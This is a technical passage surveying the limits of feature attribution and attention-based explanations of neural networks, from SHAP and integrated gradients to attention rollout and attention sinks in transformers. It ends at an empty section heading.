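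The proof relies on being able to change a model far from the input without changing it nearby. With a single feature, an input of 1 and a baseline of 0, completeness fixes the score at $f(1) - f(0)$. One model's output might rise steadily from 0 to 1 between the baseline and the input, while another's might climb from 0 to 2 at the halfway point and then fall to 1. Both get a score of 1, but raising the feature slightly increases the first model's output and lowers the second's. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a model can combine any behaviour near the input with any score.

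They cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. That inference is unsafe. Under the rule "exactly one of the two inputs is 1", both inputs get a Shapley value of zero at (1, 1), but changing either one flips the output.

A worst-case theorem leaves open whether the scores work on networks that people train in practice. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) summarise the result as showing that a large positive score doesn't establish that a feature matters if the assumptions are too general. Training may well produce a narrower range of models than the theorem allows, and the scores might be informative for those models. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that their theory can't rule this out.

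In their experiments, they trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of small images. For 20 test examples per dataset, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. They then checked how well each method's scores predicted the direction of the change and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, possibly because those networks are simple enough for a straight line to approximate them locally, but on images every method was close to guessing. The results are evidence that the theorem matters in practice, but the networks were small, so the question remains open for large language models.

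Taimeskhanov and Garreau object to the axioms themselves. They show that any method satisfying completeness, linearity and a rule that ignored features score zero must behave like gradient times input, apart from a remainder that depends on how curved the model is. They keep only linearity. In the simplest form of their proposal, with two features between 0 and 1, the score of $x_1$ is the output averaged over all values of $x_2$. For the input (1, 1), each feature scores 0.5 for the product $x_1x_2$ and 0.75 for the average of the two features, so the method distinguishes two functions that SHAP can't. But a model that always outputs 0.5 gets the same scores as the product, even though it ignores both inputs. Changing the axioms changes which models share scores, but some always will, because a few numbers can't describe a whole function.

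A more direct way to see how a feature affects the output is to change it and run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works if the model's output can't change too abruptly, but the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For ten pixels that might contain a watermark, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect a 1% effect on the output more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

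### Rankings that change with retraining

Many users ignore the exact scores and look only at which feature comes first. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, show that such rankings have a separate problem when features are correlated. They consider three requirements. A ranking is faithful if it matches the model's own scores, stable if it stays the same when someone retrains the model from a different random start, and complete if it puts every pair of features in order. (This has nothing to do with completeness in Bilodeau's theorem.)

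A lender's model might use income and the debt-to-income ratio, which tend to move together. The trained model can rely mainly on either, so income may score higher after one training run and the ratio may score higher after another. A complete ranking must put one of them first, and a stable ranking must keep the same order for both models. That order will be unfaithful to one of the models, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful.

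The proof is short because its conclusion follows almost directly from its premise that equally good models disagree. Its practical importance depends on how often they do. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. On a breast cancer dataset, the order of two correlated features flipped in 48% of comparisons between retrained models. Their detailed formulas are for ensembles of decision trees. For neural networks, the result depends on whether training tends to favour one feature in each correlated group. The paper is a preprint by independent researchers, although they used a proof checker to verify the central argument.

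The earlier theorem concerns how to interpret scores for one fixed model, but here the scores may be perfectly accurate for each model and still not support a general claim such as "income matters most to lending decisions". Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie between inputs when their order is unclear. That makes sense for studying a training procedure, but the average doesn't describe any particular network, so it can't show what one checkpoint of a language model has learned.

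### How often the methods disagree

Different methods often give different answers for the same model and input. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, began by interviewing 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Nearly all said the raw numbers weren't comparable, since LIME reports coefficients and SHAP reports shares of the output. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

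Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The most lenient is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common:

$$\frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a) \cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

Stricter measures also require a shared feature to have the same rank, sign, or both. The last two measures compare how explanations order a chosen set of features. The researchers applied the measures to LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods (plain gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad). They used four datasets, of which two were tables, one was a collection of news articles and one was a collection of photographs.

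The first table, COMPAS, has seven facts about each of 4,937 criminal defendants. For a network trained to predict the defendants' risk scores, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked these facts in broadly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement was worse on news articles, where most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely when they scored the same large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The correlation was only 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels.

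The methods can disagree without any of them being mistaken. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, while a Shapley value measures a contribution relative to a baseline, and under the AND rule these quantities differ. But users treat them as competing answers to one question. In a second study, 25 researchers and engineers looked at pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions. When they saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option, and gradient times input in 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned which explanation fitted their intuition. Of the 14 who had met disagreements in their own work, half used personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving them, and only two suggested measuring how well each explanation fitted the model.

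*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This would spare users some choices between conflicting explanations, but agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness. For example, SHAP and integrated gradients agree perfectly on the AND rule and the average, but both methods give the two functions the same scores. Developers can also build a model so that LIME and SHAP give misleading explanations of it.

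### Did the model use the passage or its memory?

In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) gave language models passages that contradicted what they had learned in training. This created cases with a known answer, as planted triggers do for image classifiers. For example, a model that would otherwise place the football club Newport County in Newport reads a passage placing it in Ankara. If it then answers "Ankara", it used the passage, and if it answers "Newport", it used its memory. In other cases, the passage was irrelevant, or two passages gave different answers.

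They tested five models with up to 7 billion parameters on four datasets. One of their methods, feature ablation, is simpler than LIME and SHAP but related to them, and neither of those was included. Feature ablation replaces one token at a time with a padding token and records how far the answer's score drops. The other methods were integrated gradients, the attention weights of one head in the last layer, and a new method called MechLight. MechLight searches all the attention heads for the one that does most to raise the model's answer above the rival answer, then highlights the tokens that this head attends to.

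With a single contradictory passage, the five highest scores from feature ablation typically removed about 20% of the uncertainty over whether the model had used the passage or its memory. MechLight's removed about 17%, and those from integrated gradients and last-layer attention removed about 9%. With two passages, MechLight did best but removed only about 25%. Position also distorted the results on long passages, where ablation and integrated gradients tended to favour the later passage and the two attention-based methods favoured the earlier one.

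Integrated gradients did better at finding the exact word the model had copied. Sun and colleagues scored each method by one divided by the rank it gave that word, so first place earns 1 and second place 0.5. With one contradictory passage, the median score was 0.31 for integrated gradients, 0.35 for MechLight and 0.18 for ablation. A method can therefore be fairly good at marking "Ankara" in the passage and still reveal little about whether the model took its answer from there. The word may stand out only because it matches the output.

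MechLight's lead suggests that information from inside the network helps, but the comparison is somewhat uneven because only MechLight needs the rival answer in advance, which an ordinary user may not have. The tests also cover only short answers that come from one clear source.

### Scoring hidden states instead of inputs

Like integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP can't tell apart two networks that always give the same outputs. To learn about a layer, an analyst has to split the network there and write it as

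$$f(x) = g(h(x))$$

where $h$ computes the hidden state after the chosen layer and $g$ is everything that follows. SHAP can then explain $g$, with parts of the hidden state as its features, and the scores indicate how much each part contributed to the output. It can also explain $h$, by treating one number in the hidden state as the output and the words as features. That would show which words affect this number, but not whether the rest of the network uses it.

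Choosing a baseline is harder for hidden states than for inputs. Covering part of a photograph with grey still leaves a photograph, but setting part of a hidden state to zero may create a state that no real input produces. One alternative is to copy in the same part of the hidden state from another input, as *MicroLens* did when it replaced Texas with California. Because this is an intervention, the resulting scores are evidence about what the network uses, but they don't show what the information is. A single number in a hidden state may have no meaning that a person could name, and identifying the information takes a probe or a similar tool.

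A high score at layer 20 also doesn't mean that layer 20 supplied the information, because the hidden state there still contains what earlier layers added. To give credit to layers, an analyst can treat each layer's own contribution as a feature and compute its Shapley value. But the three rules can again produce the same scores. Suppose two layers each get half the credit for "Warsaw". If either can supply the answer alone, as in OR, switching off just one would change nothing. If the model needs both, as in AND, switching off either would lose the answer. To find out which is true, the analyst has to switch the layers off, first one at a time and then together.

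## Attention weights as reasons for a text classifier's decision

LIME and SHAP need many extra runs of a network, but a network with an attention layer already computes an attention weight for every word it reads. Researchers have often presented these weights as the reasons for the network's decision. In 2019, two papers reported that the weights often fail to show those reasons, and a reply argued that the most striking evidence came from an unfair test. The dispute mainly concerned text classifiers, which sort texts into categories such as positive and negative reviews.

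### A recurrent classifier with one attention layer

These classifiers are older and simpler than transformers. Most begin with a recurrent network, which reads the text one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. A common type, the BiLSTM, reads in both directions, so the hidden state $h_t$ at word $t$ can hold information from anywhere in the text. The attention layer then gives each hidden state a score $u_t$ and converts the scores into weights:

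$$u_t = c^\top \tanh(W h_t + b), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{u_t}}{\sum_s e^{u_s}}$$

Training sets $W$, $b$ and $c$. The second formula makes every weight positive and makes the weights sum to 1. For a task with two classes, the output is

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

where $\theta$ is another trained list of numbers and $\sigma$ squeezes the result between 0 and 1, so that $\hat{y}$ is, for example, the probability that a review is positive.

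The output layer receives only this weighted average. If "waste" has a weight of 0.6 in a film review, its hidden state makes up 60% of the average. That hidden state also holds information about other words, so the weight doesn't show that "waste" itself made the classifier call the review negative. And each hidden state affects the result through $\alpha_t(\theta \cdot h_t)$, so even a heavily weighted one adds nothing if $\theta \cdot h_t$ is zero.

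### Agreement with other scores

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argue that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction. They trained models on seven two-class tasks, using film reviews, tweets about drug side effects, news and hospital records. The other tasks were four in question answering and one in judging whether one sentence follows from another.

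For each word, they computed two scores to compare with its attention weight. One was the gradient of the output with respect to the word, with the attention weights held fixed. The other, leave-one-out, was the change in the output after deleting the word. They compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings.

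With a BiLSTM, the average $\tau$ between attention and gradients on the two-class tasks ranged from 0.08, for newsgroup posts about baseball, to 0.47, for records of patients without diabetes. On IMDB film reviews it was 0.37, which means the two rankings put roughly two in three pairs of words in the same order, compared with one in two by chance. Agreement with leave-one-out was similar or slightly lower.

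Jain and Wallace also tried a much simpler network that processes each word separately, so that $h_t$ depends only on word $t$. Agreement between attention weights and gradients rose to between 0.65 and 0.81 on the same tasks. This suggests that much of the disagreement arises because the BiLSTM mixes the words together before the attention layer weighs them.

Jain and Wallace acknowledge that neither gradients nor leave-one-out scores are known to be correct, and the disagreements among gradient methods described earlier support this. Kendall's $\tau$ also counts every pair of words. A hospital record of 2,000 words contains many irrelevant ones, whose order is mostly noise, so two rankings could agree on the ten most important words and still get a low score. Jain and Wallace reply that such noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, which was generally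 much higher than their agreement with attention. They accept that attention might still agree with the other scores about the top few words.

### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace tested their other condition by changing only the weights and leaving the hidden states alone. They first shuffled each text's weights at random 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. For many texts the change was small, even when one word had originally received a large weight. In one negative film review, attention highlighted "waste" and the model gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Shuffling the weights typically moved that probability by 0.006.

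They then searched for the most different weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged. In its simplest form, for one alternative set $\tilde{\alpha}$, the search is

$$\max_{\tilde{\alpha}} \; \text{JSD}(\tilde{\alpha}, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\hat{y}(\tilde{\alpha}) - \hat{y}(\alpha)| \le 0.01$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 when no word has weight in both sets. For many texts, the search found weights whose JSD from the original weights was close to that maximum. In the film review, it moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was", and the prediction stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that a heatmap of the original weights is misleading, because "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction.

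The formula for $\hat{y}$ shows how this can happen. If the BiLSTM has encoded the negative verdict throughout the text, $\theta \cdot h_t$ will be strongly negative at most words, including "was", and almost any weighted average will give the same answer. A confident prediction also makes the search easier, because the average can vary more without changing the probability much. A probability of 0.01 corresponds to a weighted average of about −4.6, but any average below about −3.9 changes the probability by no more than the permitted 0.01.

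Patients with diabetes were an exception. Their records tend to contain a few telltale words, and moving attention away from those words changed the prediction considerably. Attention therefore seems more informative when the evidence is concentrated in a few words.

### Removing items until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set a lower standard by asking only whether the weights rank the hidden states correctly, whatever words those states represent. Their 24 models sorted Yahoo questions into ten topics or predicted the ratings of IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews. Some models weighed every word in the document, while others weighed the words within each sentence and then the sentences.

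To remove an item, Serrano and Smith set its weight in the last attention layer to zero, rescaled the other weights to sum to 1, and ran the output layer again. In the recurrent models that assigned weights to sentences, removing the top-weighted sentence changed the decision for 9.2% of Yahoo questions and 14.4% of IMDB reviews. Removing a different sentence at random changed 1.8% of the Yahoo decisions. A high weight is therefore better than chance at identifying a sentence that affects the decision, but removing the top-weighted sentence usually left the decision unchanged, even though the average Yahoo question has only about six sentences.

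Redundancy may explain part of this. If several sentences in a question mention sport, any one of them might be enough for the model to choose "Sports", as under the OR rule.

Serrano and Smith therefore removed items cumulatively, from the highest weight down, until the decision changed. They compared this order with a random one, with one based on the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight, and with one based on that gradient multiplied by the weight. A good ranking should change the decision after few removals. The attention order often did better than the random order but much worse than the gradient order. In 10 of the 16 models whose hidden states mixed neighbouring words or sentences, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order on more than half the test texts. In all 16, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often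 as the attention order did.

In recurrent models that weighed individual words, decisions often stayed the same until a very large share of the text had been removed. They changed much sooner in convolutional models, where each hidden state covers only a few neighbouring words. They changed sooner still in models that did not mix information between words, and there attention ranked items about as well as the gradient, or better. These simpler models had more readable weights but were between 1.5 and 6.4 percentage points less accurate than the recurrent ones.

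### Attention as one explanation among several

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but objected to their search. A trained model computes its attention weights from the hidden states, using parameters learned together with the rest of the network. The search ignored that link and chose new weights separately for each text, without showing that any single model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found the search's success unsurprising, since the model has 179 hidden states to combine into one number for an average IMDB review.

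They added that attention gives "an explanation; not the explanation", so finding an alternative does not make the original false. Jain and Wallace had anticipated this objection and replied that a model with several plausible explanations should highlight all of them. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) describes two measures of faithfulness that capture the difference. Sufficiency measures whether the highest-scored words alone reproduce the prediction, and comprehensiveness measures whether all the words that matter receive high scores. A heatmap needs only sufficiency if it is meant to show one explanation among several.

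Wiegreffe and Pinter then ran their own tests on six of the two-class datasets, first forcing the BiLSTM to give every word equal weight. On the two news datasets, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. If a model does just as well without learned attention, the weights can't be essential to its decisions, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both datasets. On short sentences from film reviews (SST), the score also fell by less than 0.01, but they kept that dataset as a borderline case.

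Next they trained eight models that differed only in their random starting point, to see how much attention varies from that alone. The weights stayed similar on SST but varied widely for patients without diabetes, so the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients are less impressive.

To meet their own objection, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model $a$ to imitate the predictions of the original $b$ while attending to different words. For each text, training minimised

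$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda \, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where TVD is the difference between the two predictions, KL is another measure of how far apart the weights are, and $\lambda$ controls how hard training pushes them apart. With $\lambda$ at 0.001, the IMDB imitator had an F1 of 0.905, against 0.902 for the original, and their predictions differed by 0.022 on average. Yet the divergence between their weights was 0.615, close to the maximum. On the diabetes records, the same setting cut F1 from 0.775 to 0.690, although an imitator with a smaller divergence of 0.409 matched the original. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention is open to manipulation, but less so than the text-by-text search had implied.

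In their last test, they used the weights as fixed attention in a simpler network that processes each word independently of its neighbours, and trained the rest of that network. The table gives the F1 scores, using imitators trained with $\lambda$ at 0.001.

| Weights given to the word-by-word network | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
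| Learned by the network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the imitator | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simpler network on every dataset, so they are not arbitrary. The imitator's weights were worse than equal weights on both film datasets, but on the anaemia dataset they worked as well as the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the dataset's excess of positive cases and to the imitator's weights being closer to the originals there than on the other datasets, although the divergence was still large, at 0.576.

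This test shows that the original weights tend to pick out words that are informative on their own, but not that the BiLSTM relied on those words. The IMDB imitator classified reviews as well as the original, presumably because its recurrent part moved the relevant information to the words it attended to. Its weights show where its output layer collected that information but not which words the information came from, and the same could be true of the original's weights.

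### Which claims survive

For recurrent classifiers, the evidence is against treating the most attended words as the ones responsible for a decision. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves warn against relying on attention for a single faithful explanation. Results from the simpler networks in both earlier papers suggest that the case for attention is much stronger when each hidden state represents one word or sentence. Neither position has definitive theoretical support, according to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024).

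Some current systems are closer to the favourable case. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts which laws apply to a legal case and presents the sentences with the highest attention weights as the reasons. The model encodes each sentence separately, so information from one sentence can't leak into another before the attention layer. It also computes separate weights for each law. The weights could still be a poor measure of how much a sentence mattered, but it is clear which sentence each one refers to.

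Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that Jain and Wallace's alternative weights are no objection if an explanation only has to be plausible. But plausibility has to be tested on people, and none of the three 2019 papers included such a test. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, ran human studies on tasks where attention agrees well with other importance scores. They tested whether attention displays increased people's trust in a model and their reliance on it, and concluded that attention can't serve as an explanation. Their study concerns how the displays affect users, so it isn't evidence for or against the displays' faithfulness to the model.

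The 2019 results may not hold for transformers, which have many attention layers. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, defend attention as an explanation in transformers by isolating the part that affects the output, which they call efficient attention. Their defense applies to this processed quantity, not to the raw weights that people usually display. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, also process the weights, multiplying them by gradients much as Serrano and Smith did in their combined ranking.

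Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, added a bonus to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in four language models. This raised the attention these tokens received by 16% to 24% at short range. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or a small LLaMA model, and gains and losses roughly cancelled out in OPT. A larger LLaMA model seemed to get worse, but they ran it only twice. Giving a token more attention therefore needn't make it more useful, though the result covers only one group of tokens.

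### Depth and training

Even faithful weights from one of the 2019 classifiers could not show how information changes from layer to layer. With a single attention layer, each word has only one weight per text, so there are no weights from other layers to compare. The layer also acts after the BiLSTM has combined the words, so its weights can't show how "what a waste of time" became evidence for a negative review. Serrano and Smith also used two-stage models with a second attention layer, but that layer weighs sentences instead of words, and it was the only one they tested.

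Attention weights could be compared at successive checkpoints, but a shift between two checkpoints may reflect a different way of collecting the same information rather than anything new the network has learned. The eight diabetes models differed only in their random starting points, yet they distributed attention quite differently over the same records.

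## Attention maps combined across the layers of a transformer

Unlike the classifiers in the 2019 debate, a transformer has attention heads in every layer. The language model BERT-base has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 attention maps for one text. A map from layer 8 shows attention between the hidden states that layer 7 produced. Each of those states already combines information from many words, so the maps don't directly show how information from each word moves through the network. Attention rollout, a method from 2020, multiplies the maps together to trace attention back to the words. The results can be badly wrong because an attention weight doesn't measure how much information passes from one state to another.

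### What the labels on a map refer to

People usually label the rows and columns of an attention map with the words of the text. These labels are accurate in the first layer, where each incoming hidden state represents one word and its position. In a later layer, a large weight from "is" to "France" means that the update to the hidden state at "is" drew heavily on the hidden state at "France", which may by then contain information from other words.

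Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured how much of each word remains at its own position. They ran BERT on 408 short texts with an average of 58 tokens. For the hidden state $e_j$ at position $j$ after a given layer, they defined the contribution of input token $x_i$ as

$$c_{i,j} = \frac{\lVert \partial e_j / \partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial e_j / \partial x_k \rVert}$$

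A token's contribution is the size of its gradient as a share of the total for all tokens. The median contribution of a token to the hidden state at its own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. An equal split among 58 tokens would give 1.7%, well below any of these figures. But in each of the last two layers, some other token contributed more than the original one at 30% of positions.

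The original word can usually still be decoded despite this mixing. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from hidden states back to input tokens, then looked up the closest token in the same text. This identified the correct token at 93% of positions in the last layer. But a map trained on the first layer's states was right less than 70% of the time on the last two layers, so the network encodes a word's identity differently at different depths. It is therefore reasonable to label the position "France", although the label leaves out much of what is stored there.

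### Different weights with the same output

A head turns each token's hidden state into a value vector, which is the information it can pass on. Its output for token $i$ is the average of the value vectors $v_j$, weighted by attention:

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Suppose there are three tokens whose value vectors are the numbers 1, 2 and 3. The attention weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) give an output of 2, and so do the weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). The later layers receive the same number in both cases, so their output cannot depend on which weights the head used.

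Brunner and colleagues call attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely. With $n$ tokens and value vectors of $d_v$ numbers, the weights can change in at least $n - d_v - 1$ independent directions without affecting the output. BERT's value vectors have 64 numbers, so a text of 128 tokens leaves at least 63 such directions. Except in extreme cases, some of these changes also keep every weight positive.

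One proposal is to subtract the part of the attention weights that cancels out and call the remainder effective attention. In BERT's middle layers, raw attention peaks sharply on the separator, a marker that BERT's input format places after each passage, but this peak disappears in effective attention.

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object that the proof by Brunner and colleagues ignores a limit on the weights a head can produce. A head computes its weights by matching a query vector from the receiving token against a key vector from each source token, and the length of these vectors limits the patterns the weights can form. Wiegreffe and Pinter similarly objected to alternative weights that no trained model had produced. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that the weights are more identifiable than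 the earlier proof implied, but still not reliably unique. They also redesigned the heads to use longer value vectors, which makes the weights unique for longer texts, and found no loss of performance across ten text classification datasets.

Unique weights would remove one source of ambiguity, but they would still describe a mixture of hidden states that are themselves mixtures.

### Multiplying the maps together

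Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced attention rollout to express each layer's attention in terms of the original tokens. Since each layer leaves a token's old contents in its hidden state, rollout averages the attention matrix $W_l$ of layer $l$ (itself usually an average over the heads) with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for a token keeping what it has. It then multiplies the results through the layers:

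$$A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I, \qquad \tilde{A} = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

Consider two tokens and two layers. The first token attends only to itself. The second gives the first token a weight of 0.6 in layer 1 and 0.9 in layer 2, and keeps the rest for itself. With one row for each receiving token, the averaged matrices are

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.45 & 0.55 \end{pmatrix}$$

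The first token can reach the second token's final state directly in layer 2, or by entering the second token's state in layer 1 and staying there. Rollout adds the two routes:

$$0.45 \times 1 + 0.55 \times 0.3 = 0.615$$

It credits the first token with 61.5% of the second token's final state. The layer 2 map alone would have suggested 90%.

Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the numbers in $A_1$ and $A_2$ as the capacities of pipes and finds the most that could flow from each input token to the final state. The direct route can carry 0.45 and the indirect one 0.3, so the first token gets a score of 0.75. The second token gets 0.55. The scores needn't add up to 1, because the method computes each token's maximum separately.

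To test both methods, they trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the model should rely on "key". They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token, ranked the words by how much this changed the probability of the right answer, and compared that ranking with the rankings from attention. The table gives the average rank correlation over 2,000 sentences.

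| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

After the first layer, raw attention no longer matches the effect of removing words, while rollout and flow match it better in the upper layers. But raw attention in the first layer, where each position still represents its own word, did almost as well as rollout through all six layers. The improvement was smaller on a larger model, DistilBERT, which is a compressed version of BERT. On 100 sentences from film reviews, the final-layer correlation with input gradients was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

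*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) points out that Abnar and Zuidema did not use any benchmark that assigns relevance independently of the network. The paper proposes a method that combines relevance scores with gradients to give a separate map for each class. Rollout gives exactly the same map for every class, because its formula contains no class score, and guided backpropagation gives nearly the same map for "cat" and "dog".

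In models that write text from left to right, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so rollout shifts credit towards the start of the text. Suppose the second token splits its attention equally between itself and the first token in every layer. It keeps 75% of its credit per layer, so after 12 layers rollout assigns 97% to the first token. Abnar and Zuidema warn of this bias and recommend correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to.

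### The size of what a head passes on

Rollout assumes that heads pass on hidden states at full size. Let $a$ and $b$ be the starting states of the two tokens, assumed to have equal length. If the heads copied these states unchanged and there were no feed-forward networks, the second token would end with $2.46a + 1.54b$. The first token's share would be 2.46 out of 4, or 0.615, which equals the rollout value.

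Now suppose the heads shrink $a$ to a hundredth of its size and still copy $b$ unchanged, with the same attention weights as before. The second token's state becomes

$$\text{after layer 1:}\quad b + 0.6(0.01a) + 0.4b = 0.006a + 1.4b$$
$$\text{after layer 2:}\quad (0.006a + 1.4b) + 0.9(0.0101a) + 0.1(0.00006a + 1.4b) \approx 0.015a + 1.54b$$

The first token now supplies about 1% of the final state. Rollout still gives it 61.5%, because its formula contains only the weights.

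Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, correct for this within a layer. They write a head's output as a sum of terms $\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$, where $f(x_j)$ is what the head would add to the receiving token if it gave all its attention to token $j$. They then measure the length of each term,

$$\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$$

instead of the weight alone. They applied this to BERT on 992 extracts from Wikipedia. By weight, the separator, the classification token at the start of the input, and punctuation marks received remarkably large shares of attention. By length, their contributions were generally small. For separators, the weight and the length of $f(x)$ had a rank correlation of −0.69, so heads tended to give them the most weight when they had the least to pass on. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. The length was also smaller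 for common words than for rare ones, a pattern that the weights alone did not show.

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the correction on a German-to-English translation model. They paired each English word with the German word that had the largest weight, or the largest weighted length, and compared the pairs with a reference alignment. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% using weights and 25.0% using weighted lengths. A standard alignment program, fast_align, had an error rate of 28.4%. Weighted lengths therefore gave more accurate word pairs, but the test measures agreement with the reference alignment more than faithfulness to what the model used.

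### Tokens that collect attention

The first token in the worked example behaves like an attention sink, a token that receives a lot of attention but contributes little. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) defines sinks by this mismatch. Sinks are usually uninformative tokens, such as the one that marks the start of a text.

Attention sinks probably arise because a head's weights must sum to 1, even when no token holds anything useful to the head. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) explains that models send the surplus attention to the first few tokens, which every later token can see. The paper tested a remedy by training a 160-million-parameter model with an extra 1 in the denominator of the attention formula, which lets the weights sum to less than 1. This reduced the problem, but the model still used some early tokens as sinks.

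New sinks can also appear partway through a network. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found tokens deep in the text that behaved normally in DeepSeek-14B until layer 22 and then became sinks. Someone comparing attention maps from before and after that layer might conclude that those tokens contained important information.

But sinks can't always be safely ignored. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) measured sinks in models that read both images and text, using the layer of each model where its sinks were strongest. In models whose layers all attend to the whole input, sinks took between 29% and 77% of the attention within the image, but the length of their contribution was only 3% to 16% of that of the head's output, and removing it barely changed the output's direction. In Gemma-4, some layers see only a limited window of the input,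 and the image sinks in those layers had value vectors of ordinary size. These sinks supplied most of the output, and removing them changed its direction greatly, even though the attention maps showed the same pattern in both cases.

Even a small value vector can matter because of its direction. *Contribution Weights* (2026) finds that sinks' value vectors tend to point against those of other tokens, and that this opposition affects the model's predictions. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.1 to an ordinary token with value vector $v$, and a weight of 0.9 to a sink with value vector $-0.1v$. The sum is $0.1v - 0.09v = 0.01v$, so the sink cancels nine tenths of the ordinary token's contribution. Measuring only the lengths of the two contributions would show that they are similar in size, but not that they cancel.

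### The half of each layer that attention leaves out

The feed-forward network in each layer doesn't move information between positions, so it has no attention weights and rollout leaves it out. But it can still change how much each token contributes to a state. For example, if the second token's state is $0.6a + 1.4b$, a feed-forward network that adds $-0.6a$ removes the first token's contribution entirely without changing any attention map up to that point.

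*Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023) extends the length-based method to include feed-forward networks. It found that these networks alter the mix of inputs both in models that fill in hidden words and in models that write from left to right. Its maps are more complete than rollout, but they still describe only where a state came from. In GPT-2 Medium, for example, a feed-forward network turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" at a single position. A map of sources could trace the result back to "Poland" without showing that the network had looked up the capital.

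### Tests that change the attention or the input

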